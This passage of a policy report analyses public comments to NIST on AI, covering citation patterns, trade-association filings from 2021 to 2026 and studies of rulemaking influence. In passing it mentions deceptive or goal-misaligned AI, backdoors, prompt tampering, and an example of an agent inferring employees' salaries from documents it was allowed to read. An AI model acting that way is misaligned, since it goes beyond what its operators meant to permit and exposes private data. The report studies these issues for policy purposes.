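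The researchers counted a source as cited only if the commenter marked it with a link, a footnote or an entry in a reference list, so a company's mention of NIST's risk framework by name alone did not count. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the citations, using a separate prompt for each style. To check its output, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand and found 4,813 passages that the model should have returned. About 80% of the links the model extracted were correct, and it found 82% of the links marked by hand. For footnotes and references, both figures were 81%.

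The researchers then sorted the sources, mostly with simple rules, such as treating a .gov address as a government document. They sorted the rest with another model and by hand. Of 26,540 citations, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to laws and court cases.

An error rate of about one in five has little effect on a comparison between groups if the model errs equally often for each. That is an assumption, because the published checks give accuracy by type of citation and not by type of commenter. A model that assigned each organisation to an industry was right in 84 of 100 test cases, and the researchers kept only its highest-confidence labels. Random errors in these labels would tend to make the groups look more alike than they are. The regression on types of evidence uses all 2,664 comments but only 26 of the 40 dockets, apparently because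 the other 14 had no comments left after filtering.

### Comparing comments of equal length

Longer comments have more room for citations, so a simple count would favour whoever writes the most. Tran and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely, to compare groups at the same length. The model also allows for organisations that cite heavily wherever they comment, and for differences between dockets. Leaving those two adjustments aside, it amounts to:

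expected citations = 4.01 × rate ratio × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

A firm's comment of typical length is expected to have 4.01 citations. The rate ratio is how many times as many citations another group's comment is expected to have at that length. It is 1.67 for trade associations and coalitions (about 6.7 citations), 2.32 for civil-society organisations (about 9.3), 2.40 for universities (about 9.6) and 0.62 for individuals (about 2.5).

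The model also gives ratios for each kind of source:

| Group | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Laws and cases | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13† | 2.29 | 3.33 | 1.73 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59† | 1.19† | 1.52† |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84† | 1.63† |
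| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

† Not statistically distinguishable from firms.

The paper's text gives slightly different values in places, such as 7.84 for university research. The order of the groups near the top means little, because the overall citation rates of universities, government bodies, civil society and associations do not differ significantly. The 95% confidence interval for universities, for example, runs from 1.74 to 3.32.

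Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. At equal comment length, firms cite fewer sources than most other organisations, and they rely mostly on websites. This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with citations. But Wagner's theory of information capture is about the total volume of information, and comparing comments at equal length removes much of that volume. In the same model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a firm that wrote twice as much as a civil-society group would cite about as many sources, despite citing far fewer per page.

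The count also misses some of the material that Wagner had in mind. A company can write six pages explaining how it tests a model without citing anything. If it links to a technical report on its own site, the link can count as a website, which falls in the same broad category as a news story. The researchers also kept only the first attachment to each submission, because they wanted the sources that commenters cited directly. Only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, and the extra files were mostly duplicates or supplementary material such as research papers. Leaving them out probably changed the averages very little, but a party that wanted to overwhelm an agency with material might well put it in appendices.

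### Firms and their associations

In comments of equal length, trade associations cite laws and cases 3.33 times as often as firms do, and government documents 2.29 times as often. They cite research about as often as firms. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms rely on informal sources and their associations make the legal and governmental case.

Suppose an agency asks for comments on AI in lending. A bank might describe how it checks its credit model and link only to its own website. The bankers' association might cite lending statutes and earlier guidance to argue that the agency needs no new rules. The bank can speak about its product on its own authority, while the association probably employs people who know the agency's law. Anyone who read only the bank's comment would underestimate how well the industry had documented its case.

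The numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because they compare all firms with all associations. Start-ups that belong to no association could partly explain why firms cite few sources. Associations from heavily regulated industries such as banking and health care would have more law to cite whatever their members did. A direct test would compare each association with its own members in the same docket.

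Food policy offers a more extreme case. Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021), in *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy*, looked at four World Health Organization (WHO) consultations on diet and chronic disease held between 2016 and 2018. They found that business associations had sent all 33 responses from makers of ultra-processed food and soft drinks or their representatives.

### Citing one's own work

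Tran and colleagues counted a self-citation whenever a commenter linked to its own organisation's website or cited a paper with an author from that organisation. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once. Thirty-eight of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%), an average of 55 each. The 38 were 13 civil-society organisations, ten firms, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Organisations of the same type still differed widely after the researchers adjusted for length and total citations, although some of the 38 may have high counts simply because they commented often and at length. Differences between the types were not statistically reliable.

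Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that "Business commenters most often refer to their own research", but their figures contradict this. Of the research works that universities cited, 40.3% were their own, compared with 15.6% for both firms and government bodies, 13.7% for civil society and 1.6% for trade associations. The university figure should be read with caution, because a computer scientist who cites a stranger in the same university's law school counts as citing the university's own work. Self-citation by universities is also easier to detect, because records of authors' affiliations are more complete for research articles than for web pages.

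When firms cited their own research, 64.1% of those citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. The figure for universities was 38.5%. The firms' percentage is based on only 117 self-citations, and Tran and colleagues offer it as a lead for further study.

Research is only a small part of self-citation. The comparison of research works includes 792 self-citations, while the total for all kinds of sources is 3,817. If the two counts use the same units, about four fifths of self-citations were links to organisations' own websites. AI companies publish many of their test results and safety policies on their websites, so a study of only their research papers would miss much of the evidence they produce about themselves.

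The very low figure for trade associations also does not rule out reliance on industry research, because this definition does not count an association citing a paper by one of its member companies as citing itself. Lauber and colleagues checked more broadly whether the food industry had funded a source or had recent financial ties to its authors or publisher. Of the 39 sources they could identify behind the associations' claims about regulation, 26 had such funding or ties. Tran and colleagues did not check who had funded the research in their dockets.

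All groups of commenters often cited preprints, which made up 41.9% of all citations to research articles. The differences between groups disappeared once the researchers adjusted for comment length and the habits of individual organisations. Of the 921 preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, though recent ones had little time to do so. AI researchers routinely post papers before review, and anyone can read them without a subscription. Citing a preprint in a comment on AI is therefore less reason for suspicion than citing an unreviewed study in a comment on sugar taxes.

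### Advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using two roles from political scientist Roger Pielke's typology: issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice to a policy they favour, and honest brokers, who present evidence that keeps a range of options open. The researchers classify civil-society organisations as honest brokers because they cite every type of source at two to three times the firms' rate, and firms as issue advocates because they cite little and rely on their own standing.

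The data cannot support these labels. A campaign group could cite forty studies, court cases and news reports in favour of a single ban and none against it. It would score well on the number and variety of its sources but give the agency only one option. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment endorsed or what each citation was for. Identifying an honest broker would require reading the comments to check whether they present evidence for more than one course of action.

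Commenters can cite the same sources for opposing claims, so a count of citations is weak evidence of how much their views differ. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* (Hardie, McCool and Freeman, 2022) examined 57 submissions on a New Zealand bill to regulate e-cigarettes. Health organisations and the industry often cited the same three sources on young people's vaping. Three industry bodies and four health organisations used them to argue that few young people vaped or that vaping was displacing smoking, while fourteen health organisations used them to argue that youth vaping was high or that youth smoking was rising.

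### Evidence in tobacco and food comments

Tran and colleagues expected firms to cite themselves more than other commenters did, and they attribute that finding to the food study by Lauber and colleagues. That study does not compare firms with other commenters. It covers only industry submissions and lists the lack of any comparison with governments or civil society as a limitation. The failure to find heavier self-citation by AI firms therefore does not contradict that study.

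Other studies do compare the sources each side cites. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) analysed key comments on whether the US Food and Drug Administration should restrict e-cigarette flavours. Opponents of regulation were more likely to rely on sources that lacked peer review and were affected by conflicts of interest. In New Zealand, Hardie and colleagues found that 64% of the publications cited by health organisations were peer-reviewed, compared with 37% of those cited by the industry. Sources with tobacco-industry connections made up 4.3% of the health organisations' citations and 15.5% of the industry's.

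As in the AI findings, firms cited less published research than the organisations on the other side. These results also include a check on whether sources were independent of industry, which the AI study lacks. The comparison is limited because tobacco and food regulators can draw on decades of independent research, whereas AI companies control access to many of the systems that outside researchers would want to test. Industry funding of a source may therefore be harder to avoid in AI, but it is no less a reason for caution.

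Lauber and colleagues also checked whether the sources supported the commenters' claims. The 26 submissions they analysed contained 114 factual claims about the effects of regulation or of voluntary alternatives. Commenters offered identifiable evidence for 56 of them. Only six claims relied on independent, peer-reviewed research. The International Council of Beverages Associations made all six, and it misrepresented the research to some degree each time.

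In one case the council told WHO that a tax on sugary drinks in Berkeley, California, had caused people to take in more calories, citing a study's data on what people reported drinking. The council did not mention that the same study found sales of the taxed drinks had fallen by 9.6% and sales of water had risen by 15.6%. The method of Tran and colleagues would count this as a citation to a research article, and so as a point in favour of the comment's evidence.

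Officials would have to look up each source to catch an error like that, which is not always possible. *Strategies used by the Canadian food and beverage industry* traces 75 citations that industry gave to Canada's health department between 2016 and 2018. The researchers could find only 54 online, and they received none of the documents that firms had described as available on request. Industry had wholly or partly funded 23 of the 54.

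A commenter can also cite research to discredit it. The beverage council listed four methodological faults in a Mexican study that had found lower purchases of taxed drinks, but did not examine the studies it favoured in the same way. Such criticism may affect the final text. Stuckler, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Textual analysis of sugar industry influence*, found a very small shift towards the industry's position between the draft and final versions of WHO's sugar guideline. They linked the shift to more frequent use of the word "low" to describe the quality of the evidence.

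## What consortia told NIST: a close reading of selected submissions

Reading trade associations' comments can show what they wanted an agency to do, which counting topics or citations cannot. Associations wrote to NIST often enough between 2021 and 2026 that a reader can see how their requests changed along with NIST's questions.

### The risk management framework, 2021–2022

NIST's July 2021 request on its AI risk management framework included harmful bias among its subjects. ITI (2021) replied with a list of problems that began with bias. It wrote that developers found it hard to tell where bias entered a system and that nobody agreed on what fairness meant. It also listed the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions, attacks on AI systems, the conflict between protecting privacy and collecting enough data to train a good model, and harms nobody had identified yet. ITI gave the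 example of a system that refuses a mortgage because of an applicant's attributes, and recommended checking whether a model's results were discriminatory.

Carvão and colleagues found that industry rarely mentioned discrimination in its comments on the 2025 Action Plan. ITI represents similar companies, so its 2021 comment supports the explanation that firms mostly answer the questions they are asked. But ITI is only one association, and the politics of the subject had also changed by 2025.

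ITI wanted a voluntary, risk-based framework consistent with international standards. It asked NIST for a method that firms could use to judge how risky a particular use of AI was, but did not want NIST itself to label any use "high-risk". It recommended "policy prototyping", in which companies and other interested parties try out a draft framework before the agency finishes it, but proposed no technical tests.

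NIST had also asked whether to cover governance, including who sits on design teams, how firms monitor their systems and how people can complain and get redress. ITI advised NIST to leave these subjects out of the first version and list them in a roadmap for later work, because the framework would be complicated enough without them. Associations rarely ask in writing for a subject to be postponed. NIST did not fully follow the advice, and its first complete draft, in 2022, made governance one of the framework's main functions.

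ITI (2022) then asked for a separate function called Respond, for dealing with AI systems that had already gone wrong, and a shared database of lessons from such incidents. It wanted more on uses that a developer had not intended, and on whether a system could affect a person's safety or fundamental rights. It also complained that NIST had left documentation out of the technical characteristics of trustworthy AI. All of this would have made the framework longer and more demanding, which suggests that associations do not always ask for less.

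The consortia also asked for less. ITI wanted lighter treatment for systems that do not deal with people, such as those that analyse weather data or detect faults on a factory floor. It also asked NIST to let each organisation decide which of its systems the framework covered. A voluntary framework already leaves firms that choice, so the request would matter mainly if a law or contract later referred to the framework. When NIST wrote that a system can do harm simply by existing, even if it passes statistical tests of fairness, ITI objected that the statement was broad and seemed to call for more than reducing harmful bias.

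When ITI commented on the second draft later that year, it welcomed the suggestions NIST had adopted and repeated many of the others. The Respond function was still missing from that draft and from the final framework. ITI also asked NIST to make clear that the developer of a general-purpose system has less control over its effects than the company that deploys it. That is often true, but saying so also moves responsibility from large developers to their customers.

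ITI's most interesting new request was for a "human baseline", in which firms would compare an AI system's errors with those of the people it replaces. If loan officers wrongly refuse 9 of every 100 good applicants and a model wrongly refuses 6, the model does better on this test. But if the officers' mistakes were spread evenly across groups and the model's all fell on one minority, the model would be worse for that minority. A human baseline is a sensible test as long as the results are broken down by group, but ITI did not include that condition.

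ITI also wanted NIST to state that a risk is not necessarily high just because nobody can measure it. This is correct, but the risk is not necessarily low either. ITI did acknowledge that the limits of measurement could cause people to overlook some harms.

### Generative AI, 2024

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *240202 Comments RFI Artificial Intelligence NIST* (2024) is a short reply to NIST's request about its tasks under Executive Order 14110. The Chamber discussed red-teaming, synthetic content and hallucination (the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact), but did not mention discrimination. It described several ways to reduce hallucination, such as choosing training data more carefully. It said little about synthetic content except that the issues were complex and needed further discussion. It asked for flexible guidance that would suit each industry and take account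 of existing law. It suggested no new test, but it wanted NIST to explain how far a company that buys an AI system can rely on the seller's red-teaming.

The deadline gave the Chamber a reason to be brief. On 9 January, it and other associations had asked NIST for 60 more days, and NIST had refused. The Chamber complained that business could therefore offer only limited feedback. We can infer little from its silence on discrimination, since a lobbyist short of time will probably write about whatever members have already agreed on.

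In April 2024 NIST published a draft profile of generative AI that named twelve risks. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) has nearly 400 members in publishing, education technology, financial information and software. It did not dispute any of the risks, but it wanted NIST to sort them under the characteristics of trustworthy AI in the older framework instead of listing them separately. SIIA thought eleven of them fit there, and it recommended dealing with the twelfth, environmental harm, elsewhere.

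SIIA was more critical of what NIST wanted organisations to do about the risks. The draft marked more than 315 actions as "foundational", meaning organisations should treat them as a minimum. SIIA objected to expecting every organisation to do all of them, whatever its system or role. It wanted NIST to present outside audits as suggestions, because auditors had no standard methods and might expose trade secrets or sensitive data. It also asked NIST to reconsider including the actions on content provenance (recording where a piece of media came from) until the technology improved.

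An appendix to the comment lists 54 entries that SIIA wanted NIST to refine. Three come from the part of the framework on testing for fairness and bias, and one from the part on environmental impact. SIIA gave general reasons for the whole list, including technical feasibility, unsettled law and the burden on firms, but did not explain individual entries, so a reader cannot tell what it disliked about the bias tests. A count by topic would show only that SIIA had raised bias.

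The draft also covered AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or deceive people. NIST had placed this under "human-AI configuration", a category that otherwise dealt with matters such as people relying too much on AI. SIIA's scheme would have put that whole category under explainability and fairness rather than safety. SIIA did not ask NIST to delete the passage on goals and deception, but Anthropic (2026) compared the draft with the final profile of July 2024 and found that NIST had dropped it.

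NIST had specialists to consult on the subject. Its list of commenters on the draft includes Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, as well as METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which both study dangers from advanced AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Fair Housing Alliance are also on it. The list does not show what any of them asked for or why NIST made the deletion. Anthropic, which objected to the deletion in 2026, does not appear on the list under its own name.

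### Six submissions on AI agents, 2026

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes three kinds of risk: an attacker may feed a model hostile data, someone may plant a backdoor in a model, or a model that nobody has tampered with may threaten security, for example by pursuing the wrong objective. CAISI did not want general comments on generative AI or on the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. NIST said the replies would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's evaluations.

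Published counts of the replies differ widely because they measure different things. Cybersecurity Dive, a news site, reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals had commented, which is the docket's total regardless of quality. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, counted over 80 substantive comments. Wallsten and Oh Lam judged which comments were substantive without publishing a rule for doing so.

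Wallsten and Oh Lam list about 70 filings, the highest of which has docket number 535. NIST had promised to post only "relevant" comments, so submissions it never posted probably account for part of the gap between 535 and 930. The list also omits the Future of Life Institute, whose *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) discusses large-scale risks from advanced AI, and two groups whose comments appear in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. A researcher who wanted to know how many people were worried about agents should start from 930, while one comparing policy proposals could start from the list and add to it.

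The table below codes six submissions. Three are from general technology and software associations: TechNet (2026), which represents technology executives; the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026); and BSA, which represents software companies. The fourth is a joint filing by the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute. The fifth, *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is from the OpenID Foundation, a technical consortium that writes standards for logging in and proving identity. The sixth is from Anthropic, included to compare the group filings with one from a single firm.

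A topic counts as "stressed" if it has its own heading, list entry, paragraph or recommendation, and as "mentioned" if it comes up only within a passage about something else. The codes for BSA, the banks and OpenID are based on accounts by Cybersecurity Dive and by Wallsten and Oh Lam. Those accounts are selective, so a topic they leave out is coded "not reported" rather than "absent".

| Topic | TechNet | CCIA | Anthropic | BSA | Bank associations | OpenID Foundation |
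|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers tamper with what an agent reads or remembers | Stressed | Stressed | Stressed | Stressed | Not reported | Mentioned |
| Agents have too much access to tools and data | Stressed | Stressed | Stressed | Stressed | Not reported | Mentioned |
| Nobody can reliably identify an agent | Stressed | Mentioned | Stressed | Stressed | Not reported | Stressed |
| An agent does harm although nobody has attacked it | Mentioned | Mentioned | Stressed | Mentioned | Not reported | Not reported |
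| Someone has planted a backdoor in the model | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Discrimination or job losses | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rules are premature or too prescriptive | Stressed | Stressed | Stressed | Stressed | Stressed | Not reported |

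Some of these codes are debatable. TechNet warned that an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. A coder who counted that warning under the fourth topic would change TechNet's code to "stressed".

The three checks on silence give different results for the absent topics. Discrimination and job losses fail the first check because CAISI asked about security and told commenters to stay within that subject. None of the three filings coded from their own text mentioned either topic, so both topics also fail the second check, at least in these filings. Their absence proves very little. The same industry discussed bias at length with NIST in 2021, when NIST asked about it.

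Backdoors are different because CAISI had named them as one of its three kinds of risk, so by the first check their absence is an omission. The omission is fairly mild, since CAISI mentioned backdoors in the notice's background rather than in a numbered question, and told commenters they did not have to answer everything. Anthropic's researchers had published a study of backdoored models in January 2024, so the company knew about the subject, but it wrote that its list of threats was not exhaustive. Wallsten and Oh Lam's ten main points from the docket do not include backdoors either, so the subject may have interested CAISI more than it did most commenters.

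CAISI also mentioned weapons, but only as a possible future consequence of poor security. Anthropic's safety policy treats biological and chemical weapons as a leading danger, but the company's filing doesn't discuss them. The filing sets aside the use of AI as an offensive tool because NIST deals with that elsewhere, which is a reasonable explanation for the omission.

CCIA's submission has the clearest omission, within a topic that the table marks as "mentioned". CCIA wrote that agents may misunderstand each other and that safeguards can limit "unintended outcomes", but it did not discuss agents that pursue the wrong objective. CAISI had named that risk, and both Anthropic and TechNet raised it, so the omission meets the first two checks. CCIA may not believe in the risk. In a passage on whether AI could become conscious, it wrote that these systems match patterns and have no independent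 agency. The omission did not keep the risk off the agenda, because NIST heard about it from others.

### What members' agreement does to a comment

A trade association needs its members to accept the comments it submits. Staff usually draft a comment and ask members to review it. When a member objects to a sentence, the easiest solution is often to delete it or make it vaguer. A demand that guidance be voluntary, risk-based and interoperable survives this process because it leaves open the questions members are likely to dispute, such as who decides which uses are risky and whose products the others must work with. If this is how associations write, their comments should be vaguer than their members' own and should avoid risks that divide the members.

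In the 2024 comments, some individual companies were more specific than the trade association TechNet. Axios reported that TechNet focused on existing legal protections and urged NIST to build on them. Salesforce did not want NIST to rely on watermarks as the main way to detect AI-generated content, and Anthropic wanted a standard benchmark for generative AI. But Amazon and Meta asked in general terms for NIST to use existing standards and partnerships.

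The 2026 docket allows a closer comparison between the filings of TechNet and Anthropic, both dated 9 March 2026. TechNet's filing does not list its members, so Anthropic serves here as an example of the kind of company TechNet represents, whether or not it is a member.

Anthropic put the most emphasis on harm caused by agents that nobody has attacked. In one of its examples, a company bars an agent from the personnel system, but the agent, without malfunctioning, works out employees' salaries from budget papers and offer letters that it is allowed to read. Anthropic reviewed a series of NIST publications and argued that none covers such a case. NIST's standard definition of a cybersecurity incident, for example, requires someone to act "without lawful authority", and this agent had permission to read every document. Anthropic asked NIST to develop terms for failures of this kind so that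 people could measure them.

TechNet's language was very similar to Anthropic's. It described agents that stay within their permissions but cause harm as "well-functioning but misaligned", where Anthropic had written of a "well-functioning, non-compromised agent". TechNet kept the contested risk but gave it only a few sentences in a section about identifying agents, and used it as another argument for standard ways to tell agents apart. It left out Anthropic's criticism of NIST's publications and the request for new terms. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft also criticised the publications, telling NIST that the existing definition of an incident does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

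The evidence so far supports the idea that agreement weakens a comment, but another shared passage does not. Anthropic objected to companies that sit between agents and websites and might block agents by default or charge them for access. This is a commercial dispute, and a firm that sells such a service would presumably take the other side. TechNet still asked for protection against "default blocking or rent-seeking by infrastructural intermediaries". In the same comment, it called for respect for merchants' consent, which online shops could cite to keep agents out. An association can reach agreement by adding material as well as by removing it. TechNet may have satisfied different members by including a request from each, which would help explain why its comment runs to 14 pages.

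TechNet's passage on identification warns about costly certificates and proprietary registries. This is similar to a warning from ACT, an association of app developers, that security standards could shut out small firms. The passage therefore corrects Wallsten and Oh Lam's claim that only ACT had raised this danger directly. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one company could capture the standards, since the commenters work in so many parts of the industry. They worry more that NIST will choose one firm's design for identifying agents, which every other firm would then have to follow.

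The associations' submissions also resemble each other. CCIA and TechNet both recommended the same industry principles for secure agents, the same British testing software and a national privacy law. Both cited US aviation regulation as a model because it had moved from prescribing designs towards setting safety outcomes. Both wanted the government to buy from several vendors, and both wanted to combine "deterministic" controls, which work the same way every time, with "reasoning-based" defences. The overlap is too specific to be a coincidence. The two associations may share members that supplied the same material, though neither filing shows where it came from.

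Wallsten and Oh Lam name nine groups, most of them trade associations, that urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary. If the same large companies belong to several of these groups, a tally of comments counts their views several times. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a university research centre, also made the related demand that NIST extend existing frameworks instead of creating new ones, so the popularity of that demand does not depend only on overlapping memberships.

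Groups with narrower memberships seem to make more specific requests. The banking associations asked for reference material for secure dealings between agents that handle financial transactions, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The OpenID Foundation filed on behalf of one small group working on threats to AI identity, which presumably had less to negotiate than the whole foundation. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued for at least one fixed safeguard outside the model, on the grounds that a model cannot be trusted to refuse every bad instruction. Anthropic made much the same case in its own filing, so in this instance a consortium of similar companies kept a member's technical argument largely intact.

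A broad membership does not always make an association's comments vague. ITI's members make everything from chips to online services, yet ITI repeatedly asked NIST for a Respond function and explained in detail what it should contain. An association can make a demand as specific as it likes if the demand places little burden on any member.

### Requests for more testing and more money

Industry wanted NIST to do more testing in both 2024 and 2026. In early 2024, according to Axios, Anthropic urged NIST to spend its "limited resources" on a robust, standard benchmark for generative AI. Two years later, Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested several of its models before release and that this work had improved them. It asked for more investment in reusable test environments, because each realistic test of an agent currently requires new engineering and the results are hard to compare.

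Anthropic also suggested that governments could put expectations about measurement into regulation "where appropriate", which goes further than the associations' standard demand for voluntary guidance. But in the same filing it opposed mandatory technical designs, as the associations did.

TechNet asked for public investment in research and in large simulations where developers could try out agents before release. It wanted NIST to support benchmarks and open-source testing tools, and described testing as one of the least developed parts of agent security. CCIA called the lack of standard tests a significant barrier to adopting agents and wanted research on automated tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) also described agents as hard to evaluate. None of the associations named a sum. The most concrete request for money came from SIIA, which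 in 2024 asked for grants to help small and medium-sized companies attend international standards meetings. SIIA acknowledged that NIST might need new funds or powers from Congress to provide them.

These requests fit the companies' commercial interests. A public test spreads the cost of development and may reassure a bank or hospital that is hesitating to buy. Anthropic wrote that regulated customers could not judge the risks of agents without standard methods. But a request for more testing is not evidence of capture, since the public also benefits from knowing which systems are safe.

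TechNet wanted to measure whether an agent resists manipulation, stays within its permissions, follows policy and leaves a usable record, and how quickly its operators notice odd behaviour. These measures are useful, but they mostly check whether an agent breaks an existing rule. The agent that worked out salaries from budget papers would pass a permissions test, since it never opened a forbidden file. It would fail a policy test only if the company had already forbidden such inferences.

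Researchers outside industry wanted to measure other things. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) presents a group of academics' findings on the reliability of agents, meaning how consistently they do what they should. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the group wanted standard ways to test reliability and argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. At 99.9%, an agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day would still fail about ten times, even without an attacker. TechNet asked for research on predictable failures and on stopping small errors from spreading, but it did not propose a minimum success rate.

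## Whether comments change what agencies do: studies of rulemaking

Associations can ask NIST for new tests, but their comments alone cannot show whether NIST acts on those requests. Most research on the effects of comments concerns binding federal rules, where researchers can compare the proposed rule with the final one to see whether the changes match what commenters wanted. Political scientists have made such comparisons since the 1990s, but they still disagree about how much comments matter and whether business benefits more from them than everyone else does.

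### The dispute over business influence

Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) examined comments on eleven proposed rules from three agencies. Businesses and their associations sent most of the comments that two of the agencies received, but Golden did not find that they dominated the outcome. Tran and colleagues place the article among several early studies that found little evidence of disproportionate business influence.

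In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that business commenters, but not other commenters, had an important influence on the content of final rules. Business influence also grew as businesses made up more of the commenters. A study of only eleven rules could easily miss a moderate advantage.

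*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2012 study by David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee as evidence that lobbying coalitions achieve more than an organisation acting alone. The mix of members also seems to matter. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies respond most to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. In Congress, bills backed by a diverse coalition were more likely to get a committee's attention, but the coalition's size made no clear difference. If the same holds at NIST, a request already made by nine trade associations would gain little from the support of a tenth and more from that of a university centre.

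Business may also have an advantage at the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews important rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, analysed more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied OMB, but not when only public interest groups did.

### Looking at single obligations

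Fan and Yao (2026) argue in *Who Gets Heeded?* that a whole rule is too coarse a unit for studying whether comments change rules. A long rule can contain hundreds of separate obligations, such as deadlines or reporting duties, and an agency may rewrite some and leave others unchanged. They selected 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, with 70,075 analysable comments. They used software to extract the obligations and a language model to match comments to the obligations they addressed. They then used text similarity to classify whether EPA had kept, edited, modified or dropped each obligation. The method produced 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 of the rulemakings.

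EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 obligations that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But within a single rulemaking, the association was weaker and may have been due to chance. The odds ratio was 1.54 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87), where 1 would mean no association.

An invented example shows how the two results can differ. Suppose a controversial rule has 100 obligations, ten of which attract many comments, and the agency revises 80% of those ten and 80% of the other 90. A quiet rule also has 100 obligations, none of which attracts many comments, and the agency revises 40% of them. Across both rules, the agency revises 80% of the heavily discussed obligations and only 59% of the others. But the comments did not make an obligation more likely to change in either rule.

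Most of EPA's revisions had no visible connection with comments. Commenters addressed 684 obligations, or 5.6%, while EPA revised more than 6,000. Even if EPA had revised all 684, roughly nine in ten revisions would have concerned obligations that no matched comment mentioned. The nine-in-ten figure probably makes EPA look more independent than it was. In the wider collection from which Fan and Yao drew their sample, 56.8% of comments consisted only of an attachment, and they added the text of 1,634 attachments. Organisations often file that way, so the missing comments may be the ones most likely to discuss particular obligations. The matching can also miss a comment that criticises a rule's general approach and leads the agency to rewrite many obligations.

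Fan and Yao also found that opposition did not lead to more revisions than support did. EPA revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could be due to chance. They take this as evidence that agencies do not simply add up preferences, but the evidence is rather weak because "revised" covers changes in any direction. An opponent who wanted a looser limit and got a tighter one would count the same as one who got the looser limit. Many obligations could also appear in both groups.

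Fan and Yao's result on organisations needs even more caution. Human readers judged EPA's changes to heavily discussed obligations merely editorial in 13 of 70 cases (19%) where organisations made up most of the commenters, and in 2 of 45 other cases (4%). Most changes in both groups were substantive. Fan and Yao also had to guess each commenter's type from the title of the submission. When they used a stricter rule, only 4 of 111 heavily discussed obligations had a majority of organisations, which is too few to test.

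The readers' check also showed that similarity of wording is a poor guide to whether a commenter won anything, which matters for studies of AI guidance. The software had classed 58 heavily discussed obligations as lightly edited. The readers asked whether a regulated party would have to behave differently, and put only 15 in that class. Replacing "30 days" with "90 days", for example, barely alters a sentence but triples the time a firm has to comply.

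Researchers can also make the opposite error and count an obligation as changed when the agency has only reworded it. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, reports far more change than Fan and Yao, who found that 67% of obligations survived unchanged or with light editing. The two studies cover different sets of rules, and Fan and Yao added a language model to Leahey's approach to recognise reworded obligations.

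### How often a change follows a comment

Other researchers have counted agencies' responses to comments. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and distinguishes acknowledging a comment from changing the binding text. *When Will They Listen?* looks at the issues commenters raised on rules with large economic effects. In *Lost in the Flood?* (2022), Balla, Beck and colleagues compared what commenters asked EPA for with what EPA did. *DOCKET* includes a test of whether agencies adopted commenters' wording.

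| Study | What it counts | Share with a matching or responsive change |
|---|---|---|
| *When Will They Listen?* | Issues raised by commenters | 42% |
| Love | Agencies' citations of comments | About a third |
| Balla and colleagues | Aspects of a rule, averaged across comments | 30% |
| *DOCKET* | Pairs of a comment and a provision that the agency changed or added | 29.6% |

These percentages are similar partly by coincidence. *DOCKET* sampled only provisions that the agency had changed or added, so its figure overstates the chance that an ordinary comment succeeds. Love counted only comments that an agency cited. Both figures also depend on what counts as a response.

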